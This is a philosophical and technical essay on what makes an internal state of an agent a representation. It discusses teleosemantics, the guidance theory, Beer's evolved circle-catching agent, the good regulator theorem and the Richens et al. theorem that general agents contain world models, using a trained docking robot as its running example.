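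An indication that an interaction is possible holds only if the environment will support that interaction. The indication's content is the set of conditions needed for this support, which the system presupposes but does not spell out. Gładziejewski writes the basic form of this content as "Circumstances affording action X, now". Representations of objects come from networks of these indications. A child can look at a toy block, throw it or chew it, and each possibility indicates the others. The network survives when the child puts the block in a toy box, but not when someone burns the block.

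Gładziejewski traces Bickhard's idea of success to self-maintenance. A candle flame keeps itself going by vaporising wax, but only in one set of conditions. A bacterium can change what it does, swimming on when it moves up a sugar gradient and tumbling when it moves down one. Each action succeeds if it helps the bacterium stay alive.

A plain policy assigns a probability to each action but does not have to anticipate any outcomes. So on the version in *Interaction and Representation*, U need not represent anything, even though the probabilities might seem to indicate what is available. If the robot also anticipated its next internal state, the one that occurs when green light reaches the middle of the image, a left turn would presuppose a green light on the left and wheels that grip the carpet. It would presuppose a dock only if the anticipated state were one that charging produces.

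Detectable error counts less against Millikan than Bickhard thinks. If a frog snaps up a pebble and spits it out, Millikan's theory implies that its visual state was false and that the frog reacted to a consequence of that falsehood. The frog doesn't need to know what made the state false, just as a patient can notice a heart problem without knowing why hearts evolved. Gładziejewski raises a different difficulty. A failed action shows that something went wrong in practice, but this counts as detecting a misrepresentation only if a representation was guiding the action.

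Trained policies also differ in whether they can detect failure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward goes to the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the policy need not receive it as an input. After training, the camera-only robot could sit beside a lamp with no dock and have no internal state that registered the failure, while the robot with the charging sensor would have one. For Bickhard, this difference affects whether U represents anything for the robot. Anderson lists detectability as an advantage of his account but doesn't include it in his definition of representation.

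### History as a transient determinant

Everyone in this debate agrees that a state's history explains how it came to have its content. Anderson distinguishes two ways history can do this. A photograph's history is a "continuing determinant" of what it depicts. If a boiler explosion happened to leave an image exactly like a photograph of his mother, it would not be a picture of her. A skill's history is a "transient determinant", which produces the skill and then ceases to matter. A pianist can't discover from facts about her past that she really knows how to play the tuba rather than the piano.

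Anderson thinks mental content is generally more like a skill. He imagines random events leaving an agent with an internal structure that guides its dealings with water bugs exactly as an ordinary concept would, and he sees no good reason to deny that the structure represents water bugs. The conclusion is attractive, but the comparison with skills doesn't prove it. Millikan can agree that the lucky agent would be good at catching water bugs. But she denies that its states have a function they could fail to perform, and therefore that they could be false. Skills aren't true or false either, so Anderson has to rely on his account of error to show that the agent's states can be.

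Rosenberg and Anderson similarly contrast their account with Millikan's. If a system malfunctions in a lucky way and its states then guide its actions successfully, they count it as representing, regardless of what it was selected to do. They also attribute to Millikan the view that error occurs when a system is not functioning according to biological norms. This is a little misleading, since a healthy beaver can slap its tail when there is no danger, and the slap will be false.

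The theories usually agree in ordinary cases. A beaver's tail slap also means danger on Anderson's account if beavers use it to guide their actions with respect to danger, for instance by taking the location of the splash into account as they head for the nearest shelter. The case would be stronger if they also watched that spot for further signs of danger.

Millikan takes the magnetosome in magnetic bacteria to represent the direction of oxygen-free conditions. Anderson replies that the magnetosome's pull guides the bacterium only with respect to the magnetic field, because the bacterium never monitors oxygen or adjusts its behaviour to it. He concludes that these bacteria are too simple to represent anything, because representations guide actions and the bacteria's behaviour, though goal-directed, does not count as action in the technical sense. The camera-only robot is more sophisticated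 because it uses feedback to correct its course, but like the bacterium, it never checks for the thing that makes its behaviour useful.

Anderson's main argument against letting history fix content concerns a tribe with an inner structure, or "belief", that prevents its members from eating tree frogs. The frogs are poisonous, and the structure has survived partly because members who avoid the frogs live longer. Washing a frog in salt water removes the poison. Anderson then continues the story in two ways:

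- In one version, a second structure causes the members to wash the frogs thoroughly. They monitor how slippery each frog feels and eat only the ones that are no longer very slippery.
- In the other, the second structure causes them to take each frog to a cave and listen. They always release unwashed frogs, and they usually release washed ones but occasionally eat them.

Eating some frogs is an advantage in both versions, so the two structures are inherited together. Anderson says the original belief means "tree frogs are poisonous" in the washing tribe and something like "tree frogs are forbidden" in the cave tribe. The basic evolutionary story can be the same in both versions, so he concludes that present behaviour must determine the belief's content.

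On a consumer-based theory, the state would probably mean "poisonous" in both tribes, since avoiding the frogs helped only because they were poisonous. That sounds wrong for the cave tribe, but partly because Anderson describes its members as listening for the will of an oracle. If we knew only that some creatures carried frogs to a cave, paused and usually let them go, "forbidden" would be a much less obvious reading of their state. The example still shows that creatures can use a state in different ways even though the same fact about the world explains why they have it. Similarly, two trained policies could earn the same reward while one monitored the light and the other monitored the charging current.

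### Roberts's objections

In *Guidance, Selection, and Representation*, Roberts (2009) objects that the theory cannot explain an important kind of misperception, and that the contents it assigns are too indeterminate and don't match the ones we naturally use to explain behaviour. Anderson wrote the reply with Anthony Chemero, not Rosenberg.

A person can misperceive something and still act on it successfully. In the Titchener illusion, two equal discs look unequal because of the circles around them. Anderson and Chemero describe an experiment by Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale that used poker chips as the discs. The experimenters asked people to pick up the left chip if the two looked the same size and the right chip if they looked different. People's choices showed that the illusion had fooled them, but as they reached, their fingers opened to fit the chip's real size. Because they picked up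 the chip successfully, it is unclear what failed action could explain the misperception.

Anderson and Chemero answer that there were two actions, each guided by a different representation. The one that guided the choice was in error, and the one that guided the grasp was accurate. They admit that the word "think" in the instructions complicates the example, since people who report how things look to them are arguably correct. If the task had been to pick up the larger chip, the choice would have failed. They add that a real counterexample would need a representation that was in error even though every action it supported would succeed. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to test. Whenever an action succeeds despite an apparent error, a defender can look for a second representation or for some other action that would fail. The chip experiment at least provides separate evidence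 for two representations, because the error affected the choice but not the grip.

Roberts raises the problem of indeterminacy by asking whether a frog represents something as a fly or as a black speck. Anderson and Chemero reply that the guidance theory identifies which entity a token represents and does not aim to say how best to describe it. The fly and the speck are the same entity, which is the focus of the frog's action. How to describe the frog's state depends on the whole range of actions the token supports. Even if scientists could never settle on a description, this would not show that the frog's target was ambiguous. The reply helps only partly with U, because the lamp and the dock are different entities and the theory has to choose between them.

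Roberts objects that the guidance theory assigns implausible contents, adapting Pietroski's story of the kimu, whose attraction to red keeps them away from their only predator. Rocks, trees and prairie voles can all be red. If such an animal guides its movements with respect to all these things, the theory seems to imply that it represents voles, though it cannot represent them. Anderson and Chemero reply that the focus of its action is the red, not whatever happens to be red. This answer is plausible, and it supports the view that the camera-only robot represents green light. It differs from Papineau's answer, on which such a state could represent predators.

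Roberts proposes that representations help a subject select actions and that they depict affordances, the opportunities and obstacles its surroundings present for its goals and plans. On this view, U might mean something like "a left turn is worth taking here". Anderson and Chemero define affordances as relations between an animal's abilities and features of its situation. For example, a flight of stairs is climbable for someone whose legs are long enough for the steps. They think animals perceive affordances directly, and that also representing them would be unnecessary. Chemero is more sceptical than Anderson and doubts that any of the illusions they discuss requires representations.

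### Does "motivating reason" presuppose representation?

We usually explain what a person did by what she believed and wanted. If a motivating reason had to be a belief or a desire, the guidance theory would explain representation in terms of representation. Rosenberg and Anderson avoid this simple circle by requiring that the notion of a motivating reason also apply to plants. But they still need something to make photosynthesis, rather than warmth, the reason a plant turns toward the sun.

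They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This risks presupposing representation, because an interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires to the whole robot before U can have any content. It also doesn't settle whether the robot wants to reach the dock or the lamp, since either desire would predict the same movements as long as the lamp stands at the dock.

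History could settle what a state represents. When Anderson considers how one might argue that the bacteria represent oxygen-free water after all, he cites their evolutionary history to show that they go down because such water is there. He insists that their motivating reason would still consist in facts about how they behave. But their behaviour alone does not distinguish oxygen-free water from magnetic north, which is why he needed the evolutionary history. Similarly, the training history gives us a reason to say that the robot turns left because the dock is there. If that history is what makes this the robot's motivating reason, then content still depends on history, and the theory is much closer to Millikan's than Anderson intends.

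Rosenberg and Anderson also suggest that the purpose could belong to the subject itself, as when an organism keeps its internal condition stable. This is more promising for trained policies, because engineers can disturb a system and see which condition it works to restore. The robot with the charging sensor keeps searching until current flows, so in this thin sense docking is its present purpose. Engineers can discover this without crediting the robot with beliefs or consulting its training. But on this reading, a motivating reason can only be something the system monitors. The plant would turn to get light, not to photosynthesize, and U in the camera-only robot could represent the green light but not the dock.

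## Whether steering action is enough: control without representation and the demand for correspondence

Teleosemantics and the guidance theory disagree about what unit U in the dock robot represents, but both make it fairly easy for a state to represent something. Two groups of critics think the theories make it too easy. Sceptics explain much skilled action without representations, while the second group also requires a structural match.

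### Skill without representation

In the 1980s, roboticists usually designed a robot to build an internal description of its surroundings, work out what to do from the description, and then act. Rodney Brooks built robots that skipped the first two steps. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he defended a "subsumption architecture", in which several simple control layers run at once and each links sensing directly to movement. In one of his robots, the lowest layer prevented collisions, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central description of the room, but it could sense a wall again whenever the wall's position mattered.

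Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, credit this approach with insect-level intelligence but say that it then stalled, partly because each extra layer makes the whole harder to design. They also think that robots without representations can't manage "representation-hungry" problems, which require past information or knowledge of the context beyond what the senses supply.

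The philosopher Tim van Gelder took his example from an older machine, James Watt's governor for steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage from the arms narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. If θ is the angle of the arms and ω is the speed of the engine, the arms obey

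θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where n is the gear ratio, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. A second equation gives the change in ω, which depends on θ because the arms control the valve.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. He objected that each speed has its own angle only when θ″ and θ′ are zero (with the arms raised, cos θ = g/(l(nω)²)). At other times the angle lags behind the speed while also changing it. He thought the two equations captured this relationship completely, and that calling the angle a representation would add nothing to the explanation. William Bechtel replied that the valve responds to the engine's speed only through the angle, so the angle does stand in for the speed. The lag doesn't refute this, since a thermometer also lags behind the temperature of a bath and still indicates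 it.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who deny that selection can give a state content, extend the sceptical view to human skill. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) quotes their example of someone chasing and grasping a swirling leaf. Hutto and Myin say that such acts are directed at things in the world "yet without representing them", and they would explain action by "reactivations and re-enactments" instead. The example is weaker evidence than the governor, because nobody can take apart the mechanism behind the grasp to check for representations.

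### An agent that catches circles

Researchers can examine the inner workings of a simulated agent, and if an automatic process produced its controller, they can't be accused of deliberately leaving out representations. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyzes such an agent in great detail.

The agent is a disc, 30 units wide, that slides left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time. Its task is to catch circles 30 units across and avoid diamonds with sides of 30. Its eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and a ray gives a stronger signal the nearer the object it hits. Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and drive two motor neurons. The general equation for the state s of each neuron is

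τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + bⱼ)) + Iᵢ

where τ sets how slowly the neuron changes, w is the weight of a connection, σ is an S-shaped function, g and b are adjustable constants, and I is input from outside. Since a state changes gradually, it can bear traces of what the agent saw earlier.

An evolutionary algorithm adjusted these numbers to improve the agent's score on 24 falling objects. The agent got more points for ending up close to circles and far from diamonds. Seven of the fourteen runs produced agents that scored above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

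This agent centres an object in its view, scans it from side to side, and then either settles beneath it or moves away. Beer presented altered shapes to find out which feature mattered. A single corner on the left or right of a circle made the agent avoid it, whereas a corner pointing at the agent made little difference. Across a variety of shapes, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 units, between the circle's 30 and the diamond's 42. Beer also swapped circles and diamonds for each other in mid-fall. Whether the agent treated the object as the old shape or the new one depended on when the swap happened, and the result flipped several times as the swap came later in the fall. The agent was not stably committed to catching or avoiding until its movement was nearly complete.

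Beer found no circle detector or corner detector among the interneurons, and no combination of their activity that stood for width, although the behaviour depended on width. The same interneurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. Their activity mattered because it changed how the agent was moving and how it would respond to later input. Beer accepts that the agent does more than react, since the same view can produce different movements depending on its internal state. But physical systems in general have internal states, and he does not think having them is enough for representation.

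Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, calls Beer's analysis a "tour de force". But the analysis shows only that Beer did not find the kind of representation he expected, a state with an intelligible meaning of its own. A theorist with a different idea of representation might look for something else. Beer also concedes that the object is always in view, so the agent has little need for anything to stand in for it.

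### The job description challenge

Beer warns that stretching the word "representation" to cover mechanisms like this one "is just going to confuse everyone". William Ramsey developed a similar worry into a test, the "job description challenge", in his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). As Gładziejewski explains it, we take a notion of representation that scientists use, identify the job a state has to do to count as a representation in that sense, and ask whether a state that does this job is recognisably representing anything. If we could describe the state as one more cause in a chain and lose nothing from the explanation, the notion fails. The challenge therefore addresses the status question but not the content question.

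Ramsey applies the test to "receptors", such as a neuron in the visual cortex that fires reliably when a certain stimulus is present. Neuroscientists often say that the neuron represents the stimulus. But reliable correlations are everywhere, so correlation can't be sufficient for representation. Following Dretske, we might also require that the correlation make the state useful to the larger system. The firing pin of a gun meets this condition too. It moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, which is why it can do its job of setting off the round. Yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger pull.

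One could add that a real receptor is useful because it carries information. Ramsey answers that this differs from being useful because of a correlation only if something in the system understands what the receptor's activity implies. A person reading a fuel gauge understands what its reading implies, but there is no such person inside a brain. He concludes that receptors, of which U is one, merely pass causes along.

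Describing U as a mere cause might leave something unexplained. Shea argues that even when we can identify the neural causes of behaviour, we understand why they produce that kind of behaviour only if we know what they are about. A list of activations and wheel movements certainly wouldn't explain why the robot keeps ending up at its dock. But adding that the lamp always stands at the dock would explain the robot's success without giving U any content. For a system as simple as U, Ramsey's view seems more convincing than Shea's.

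Gładziejewski argues that interactivism and the guidance theory also fail the challenge. He agrees with Bickhard that the conditions an action needs to succeed could help explain content. But he takes Bickhard to hold that having content is just being linked to an action with such conditions. In that case, we could describe the action and its conditions without mentioning representations. Bickhard says that the content is only implicit, but this assumes that the state has content.

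Gładziejewski also uses the circle-catching agent as a counterexample. The agent can take two actions, either of which can fail, and the patterns of interneuron activity that lead to them seem to compete. Interactivism would therefore seem to count these patterns as representations, though Beer found none. The counterexample is weaker against the stricter version of interactivism that Gładziejewski mentions, which also requires a system to anticipate its own later states. Nothing in the analysis suggests that the agent does this.

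He uses the frog to argue against the guidance theory. The neurons that trigger its strike are in a part of the brain called the optic tectum, and they are receptors that guide action. Rosenberg and Anderson had tried to head off this objection by contrasting the frog with a slime mould, whose movement light controls directly. In the frog, the links between stimulus, neurons and response can be broken. Bits of paper can activate the same neurons as flies. And if surgeons remove the tectum on one side, the nerve fibres from the eye eventually grow into the intact side, and the frog snaps at the place where the fly's mirror image would be.

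Gładziejewski is not convinced. He argues that the things that activate the neurons do share causal features, since they are all small and dark and move in a certain way, and that the rewired frog shows only that someone has rearranged a causal chain, as one could with a light switch or a tap.

He also thinks that learning from failure doesn't turn a mere cause into a representation. He imagines two robots whose networks contain no representations. One uses feedback about failure to correct its current movement, and the other uses it to adjust its weights, which changes how it acts later. He sees no reason why delaying the correction would turn the second robot's states into representations. If he is right, adjusting U by reward would not by itself have made it a representation.

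### Maps and the two-factor theory

Anderson and Chemero accept that not everything that guides action is a representation. Gładziejewski proposes a further requirement, using the example of three people crossing an unfamiliar city. The first follows a local, the second follows a trail of little red balls, and the third uses a map. All three have a guide, but he says only the map guides by representing. It works because the spatial relations among its parts match the relations among places in the city. If the station is between the bridge and the market on the map, it is between them in the city too.

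On his two-factor theory, a representation guides action with respect to something, and its success depends, not by accident, on its structure matching that thing's structure. This dependence is causal, so swapping two streets on a traveller's map and changing nothing else would make the traveller more likely to get lost. The match can be partial, as on the London Underground map. Rosenberg and Anderson accept that some representations work this way, but consider it only one of several ways.

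A map needs a reader, but Gładziejewski argues that a brain or a robot could contain a map-like representation that does not. The example comes from Rick Grush's theory that the motor system contains an "emulator", a model of the muscles and skeleton that predicts the results of a movement. The emulator helps only to the extent that its parts interact as the parts of the body do. The system also compares the emulator's predictions with feedback from the senses, and detecting a mismatch would mean detecting an error in a representation, not just a failed action.

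The difficulty is to exclude receptors. Gładziejewski says that the second factor can't be mere correlation, because then the frog's neurons would qualify. But the angles of the governor's arms, once settled, are in the same order as the speeds of the engine, and if someone bent the linkage and spoiled this match, the engine would run badly. Success seems to depend on a structural match here too. The best reply is probably that a map has many parts at once, and that its use depends on the relations among them. This is why a traveller can use it to find a route nobody has shown her, and a single angle offers nothing comparable. The drawback is that this reply would also disqualify many of the single-neuron "representations" in neuroscience.

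### Information that the sensors lack

Beer's agent always has its object in view. Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents for a task that requires memory, and measured how much their internal states revealed about the environment beyond what their sensors did. They call this quantity R and treat it as the amount of representation. With E for the environment, S for the sensors and M for the internal states, including those that drive the motors,

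R = I(E : M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. R is therefore the uncertainty about the environment that remains once we know the state of the sensors, minus the uncertainty that remains once we also know the internal states. Suppose that, given the state of the sensors, a block is equally likely to be large or small, which is one bit of uncertainty. If we can always tell the block's size once we also know the internal states, R for size is 1 bit. If the internal states only copy the sensors, as in a digital camera, R is zero.

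The agent moves along the bottom of a 20 × 20 grid while a block two or four units wide falls diagonally. It has to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. It has four sensors with a gap in the middle, and five of the eight patterns they can produce are ambiguous. To succeed, the agent has to compare what it senses at two or more times. The experimenters described the environment with four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is active, which side the block is on, how big it is and which way it is moving. They admit that this choice reflects their own view of what matters.

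They evolved two kinds of controller, neural networks whose wiring could evolve and "Markov brains", which here were networks of logic gates. Each controller had 16 nodes, and each kind evolved for 10,000 generations in 200 separate runs. Eighteen of the Markov brains handled all 80 test cases correctly, while the best neural networks handled 77. R rose over the generations in both kinds. In the Markov brains, the motors also came to depend less on the latest sensor readings, which suggests that internal states guided behaviour more.

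Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R should predict an agent's success in the long run, but their results only partly support this. R correlated with performance among the final Markov brains (Spearman's r = 0.55) but not among the neural networks (r = −0.10, P = 0.15). A network evidently can get better at a task without much change in R, as happened in an earlier experiment they mention, which used neural networks with a fixed layout. They suggest that neural networks of this kind have more difficulty forming memories.

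R is also a measure of correlation, though a demanding one. A state could raise R without affecting what the agent does. And because R is an average over many occasions, it doesn't specify what a state represents about the block on any one occasion, or whether that content is false. The paper that defines representation by R says that such representations can misrepresent, because internal states, unlike sensors, can fail to fit the present environment. But identifying the false states requires a further account of content.

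Many philosophers think that explaining tasks involving absent things requires representations. Degenaar and Myin (2014) disagree in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*. They argue that whether we need representations to explain thought about absent or abstract things depends on whether we need them to explain simpler kinds of cognition. On this view, an agent's memory of a block could just be a lasting effect of having sensed it. This position is consistent, but it means no amount of evidence for memory could count against the sceptic about representation.

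### Value estimates and active consumers

Rusanen and colleagues defend representations in action control by appealing to reinforcement learning. They argue that grasping a swirling leaf is harder than Hutto and Myin suggest. A person has to combine vision, touch and the sense of where her limbs are, control her eyes, arms and posture together, and sometimes try movements that she has never made before. In the model they describe, the agent estimates the value V(s) of each state, which is the total future reward it can expect from there, with later rewards usually counting for less. It then chooses the action a with the highest

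Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

summed over the possible next states s′. The probabilities come from a forward model, which is another name for a world model.

They say that value estimates represent expected outcomes and forward models represent possible future states. Neither has the function of describing the present environment, and reward measures how well they work. They think Hutto and Myin wrongly assume that representations have to resemble perceptions, and they trace this assumption to early research on "fly detectors" in the frog. They add that, strictly speaking, the forward model represents states of the algorithm's own "synthetic" environment and not the physical world, though success in the real world often requires the two to correspond well enough.

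This argument works well for forward models. If the predicted transitions match the real ones, and the agent does worse when they don't, the model satisfies the two-factor theory. The argument is weaker for trained policies in general, because not every algorithm builds in a forward model. The dock robot has none built in, although researchers report signs of planning in some game-playing networks trained without one. Rusanen and colleagues also acknowledge that philosophers do not yet have an adequate account of representations like value estimates.

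Butlin adds a condition on the consumer to answer the same complaint, that theories like Millikan's count too many states as representations. Others had instead required the producer to have perceptual constancy mechanisms, such as those that let us see a person as the same size while she walks away. Butlin thinks this excludes too much, and that even a simple sensor can produce representations as long as the consumer that uses its output is capable of independent action. The firing pin has no such consumer, because the cartridge does nothing until the pin strikes it.

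### Which simple systems qualify?

The table applies these criteria to four systems. The thermostat is the old-fashioned kind, in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Most of the verdicts come from applying the theories, not from claims their authors have made.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Watt governor | Circle-catching agent | Unit U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
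| Guidance theory | Arguable | Arguable | Probably | Yes (green light) |
| Interactivism | No | No | Only if it need not anticipate outcomes | No |
| Job description challenge | No | No | No | No |
| Two-factor theory | Only on a loose reading | Only on a loose reading | No match found | No |
| R above zero | No | No | Probably | No |
| Active consumer | No | No | Unclear | Depends on "independent" |

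The thermostat and the governor are hard cases for the guidance theory. Both continuously monitor what they regulate, unlike the magnetic bacteria, which never check for oxygen. Still, Rosenberg and Anderson could say that the environment controls the devices' behaviour directly, as they say of the slime mould. For the measure R, the thermostat's strip and the governor's arms are the sensors, and neither device has another internal state that could carry extra information.

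The circle-catching agent probably has an R above zero, because its neurons retain traces of earlier views, but Marstaller and colleagues did not measure it. The active-consumer condition is hard to apply to this agent because its five interneurons all affect one another, so there is no obvious line between a producer and a consumer.

U has an R of zero as long as it depends only on the current camera image, because its activation can then be worked out from the image and adds no information to it. It is less clear whether U has an active consumer. The part of the network that drives the wheels also responds to other units, and it can turn the robot right or roll it forward when U is low. That is more than a cartridge can do, but the wheel-driving part may only be responding to several triggers instead of one.

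The engineers could change some of these verdicts. If they added connections that kept a unit active after the lamp left the camera's view, R would rise above zero, though Ramsey could call the unit a firing pin with a delay. To satisfy the two-factor theory, the robot would need a set of states whose relations to one another matched the layout of the room, and it would have to reach the dock less often when they didn't match.

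## Whether acting well requires a world model: the theorems

The dock robot reaches its dock although nobody gave it a predictive model of the world. Several theorems are supposed to show that a more capable agent would need one. The best-known theorem proves much less than its title suggests. A newer one does link competence to prediction, but only for agents that can pursue many different goals.

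### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby wanted to show that controlling anything complicated, such as the traffic around an airport, requires building a model of it. They thought neuroscientists would learn from the same proof what a brain has to do.

Their setup has a set S of events in the system, a set R of responses by the regulator, and a set Z of outcomes. A fixed rule ψ gives the outcome of each combination, z = ψ(r, s). A regulator is described by the probabilities p(r | s) of its responses to each event. It counts as successful if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimising their entropy,

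H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

On cold mornings, a greenhouse regulator might sometimes turn on the heating, which brings the greenhouse to 20 degrees, and sometimes do nothing, which leaves it at 10. This regulator is not optimal, because the outcomes would be more predictable if it always chose the response that led to the more common temperature. An optimal regulator must produce a single outcome for each event. Where several responses lead to that outcome, we can keep one and discard the others without changing H(Z). This leaves a function h that assigns one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this function a model, and write that the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

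This is a very weak notion of a model. The function h might map a cold morning to turning on the heating, but it does not predict what the heating will do. Nor does h have to distinguish one event from another. If doing nothing always produces the same outcome, a regulator that always does nothing is optimal, and its h is constant. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, though they call these regulators unnecessarily complex.

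John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's original paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. On his reading, the proof shows that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the values of the system's variables and then chooses its response from them. Equivalent regulators give the same responses but can arrive at them differently, so the theorem doesn't show that a good regulator works out those values internally.

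An outcome can also have low entropy and still be bad. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a regulator that could fight the garbage in the streets with mixed success. If it does nothing, the streets are reliably full of garbage, so entropy is minimal and the regulator counts as "good". Another commenter replies that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular. The paper does define success that way, but this makes the theorem much less interesting to anyone who wants to know what competent action requires.

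Writers still use the slogan despite these objections. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model, and says that a thermostat has one, but denies that the theorem has anything to do with consciousness. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg are more cautious in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They draw on the idea of a model as an isomorphism, a one-to-one match of structure, but say that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

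Wentworth's repair introduces an idea that matters for the later theorems. Suppose an agent has to store what it learns about a system before it finds out which task it will face. If every difference in the system would change the best strategy for some possible task, the agent must store all the information its evidence provides about the system to do as well as possible, whereas an agent with only one task can discard most of it.

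### Changed environments and changed goals

Richens and Everitt proved a related result in 2024. As *General agents contain world models* summarises it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model contains more than the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). In the dock robot's room the lamp and the dock are always in the same place, and a table of transition probabilities could record this perfectly without showing whether the dock would move if someone moved the lamp. A robot could pursue any goal in the undisturbed room without knowing this, but it would need to know it to cope when people start moving lamps.

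Richens and three colleagues then asked what an agent must know to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. In *General agents contain world models*, they present their answer as a challenge to Brooks's view that an agent can use the world itself as its model.

Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that its transition probabilities don't change over time. The environment must also be "communicating", which means that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the state completely and that its policy is goal-conditioned and deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

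The goals are instructions about states and actions. A basic goal might require the agent to be in the kitchen now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can form sequences, and a goal can offer a choice of sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence, which here is three.

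The theorem doesn't assume that the agent is perfect. It assumes a maximum failure rate δ, measured against the best policy anyone could have. For every goal up to depth n,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible P(success))

If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. Failing at a goal that is nearly impossible under any policy therefore doesn't count against the agent.

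Under these assumptions, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for n greater than 1. The proof is a recipe for obtaining the estimates, and it needs no access to the agent's activations. We only have to give the agent goals and see what it does first.

### Finding a probability from a choice between bets

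Suppose the engineers retrain the dock robot so that it accepts goals, and they want to know how often a left turn succeeds on a patch of loose carpet. Here s is the robot's position on the patch facing north, a is the left turn, and s′ is the same position facing west. The engineers give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left now, then go to the patch and try the left turn there 100 times in all, ending up facing west at most k times; or
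- turn right now, then go to the patch and try the left turn there 100 times in all, ending up facing west more than k times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of the alternatives. Everything after that is the same either way, so the choice is a bet on how often the turn will succeed. The engineers can note the first action without waiting for the 100 turns, then start again with different values of k to find where the robot's choice changes.

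If the true probability is 0.30, the chance of at most 29 successes is about 0.46 and the chance of at most 30 is about 0.55. A perfect agent would therefore switch from betting on "more than k" to betting on "at most k" when k rises from 29 to 30. Engineers who see this switch can conclude that the probability is about 0.30. They could work out the whole transition function by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

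An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong k, but not far from the right one. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. In this example, the first k at which it bets on "at most k" must lie between 28 and 32. If it switched at k = 45, it would still be betting on "more than 44" at k = 44. That outcome is very unlikely, so its failure rate would be far above one half.

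Each of the 100 visits adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to the patch and turning, and one for the result. With the first action, the goal has a depth of 201. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.065 here, whereas the range from 28 to 32 limits it to 0.02. The guarantee is looser because the proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and doesn't use the shape of this one.

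The error bound is largest for a transition that happens half the time. For P = 0.5 and a depth of n = 101, which corresponds to 50 visits, the error is at most 0.07 if δ = 0, 0.10 if δ = 0.5, and 0.22 if δ = 0.9. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, and we could learn little about P from its choices at this depth. But at a depth of 10,001, the bound for the same agent falls to 0.022. So even an agent that usually fails must be sensitive to the transition probabilities if it succeeds a tenth as often as the best policy on very long tasks.

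For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is 0.014 even for a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues accept that agents don't have to learn such transitions. An agent might do very well without knowing whether a wheel falls off once in a thousand turns or once in ten thousand.

### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in a given state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. To recover the probabilities, they used simpler bets, between a run of successes and a run of failures.

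The estimates improved with more experience and deeper goals. With a maximum depth of 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for those with 10,000. With a maximum depth of 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Nearly all the benefit of depth came early. For the most experienced agents, the error was already down to 0.034 at a depth of 50.

However much experience they had, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, because their average failure rate was low. This is encouraging, since any real agent will probably fail completely on some goal.

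But these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to choose actions. The experiment shows that researchers can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether a network trained without a model would contain anything similar, which is the case the debate is about.

### Short-sighted and random agents

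The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove that this reflects a real limit for "myopic" agents, which care only about the state that immediately follows their next action. A perfect myopic agent has to know which action is most likely to lead to a desired set of states, but not how likely. The proof considers an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, and no choice can reveal them. In other environments, the policy reveals something about how actions rank. If the agent turns left when the goal is to face west at the next step, then no other action is more likely to achieve that, but this doesn't limit the probability itself.

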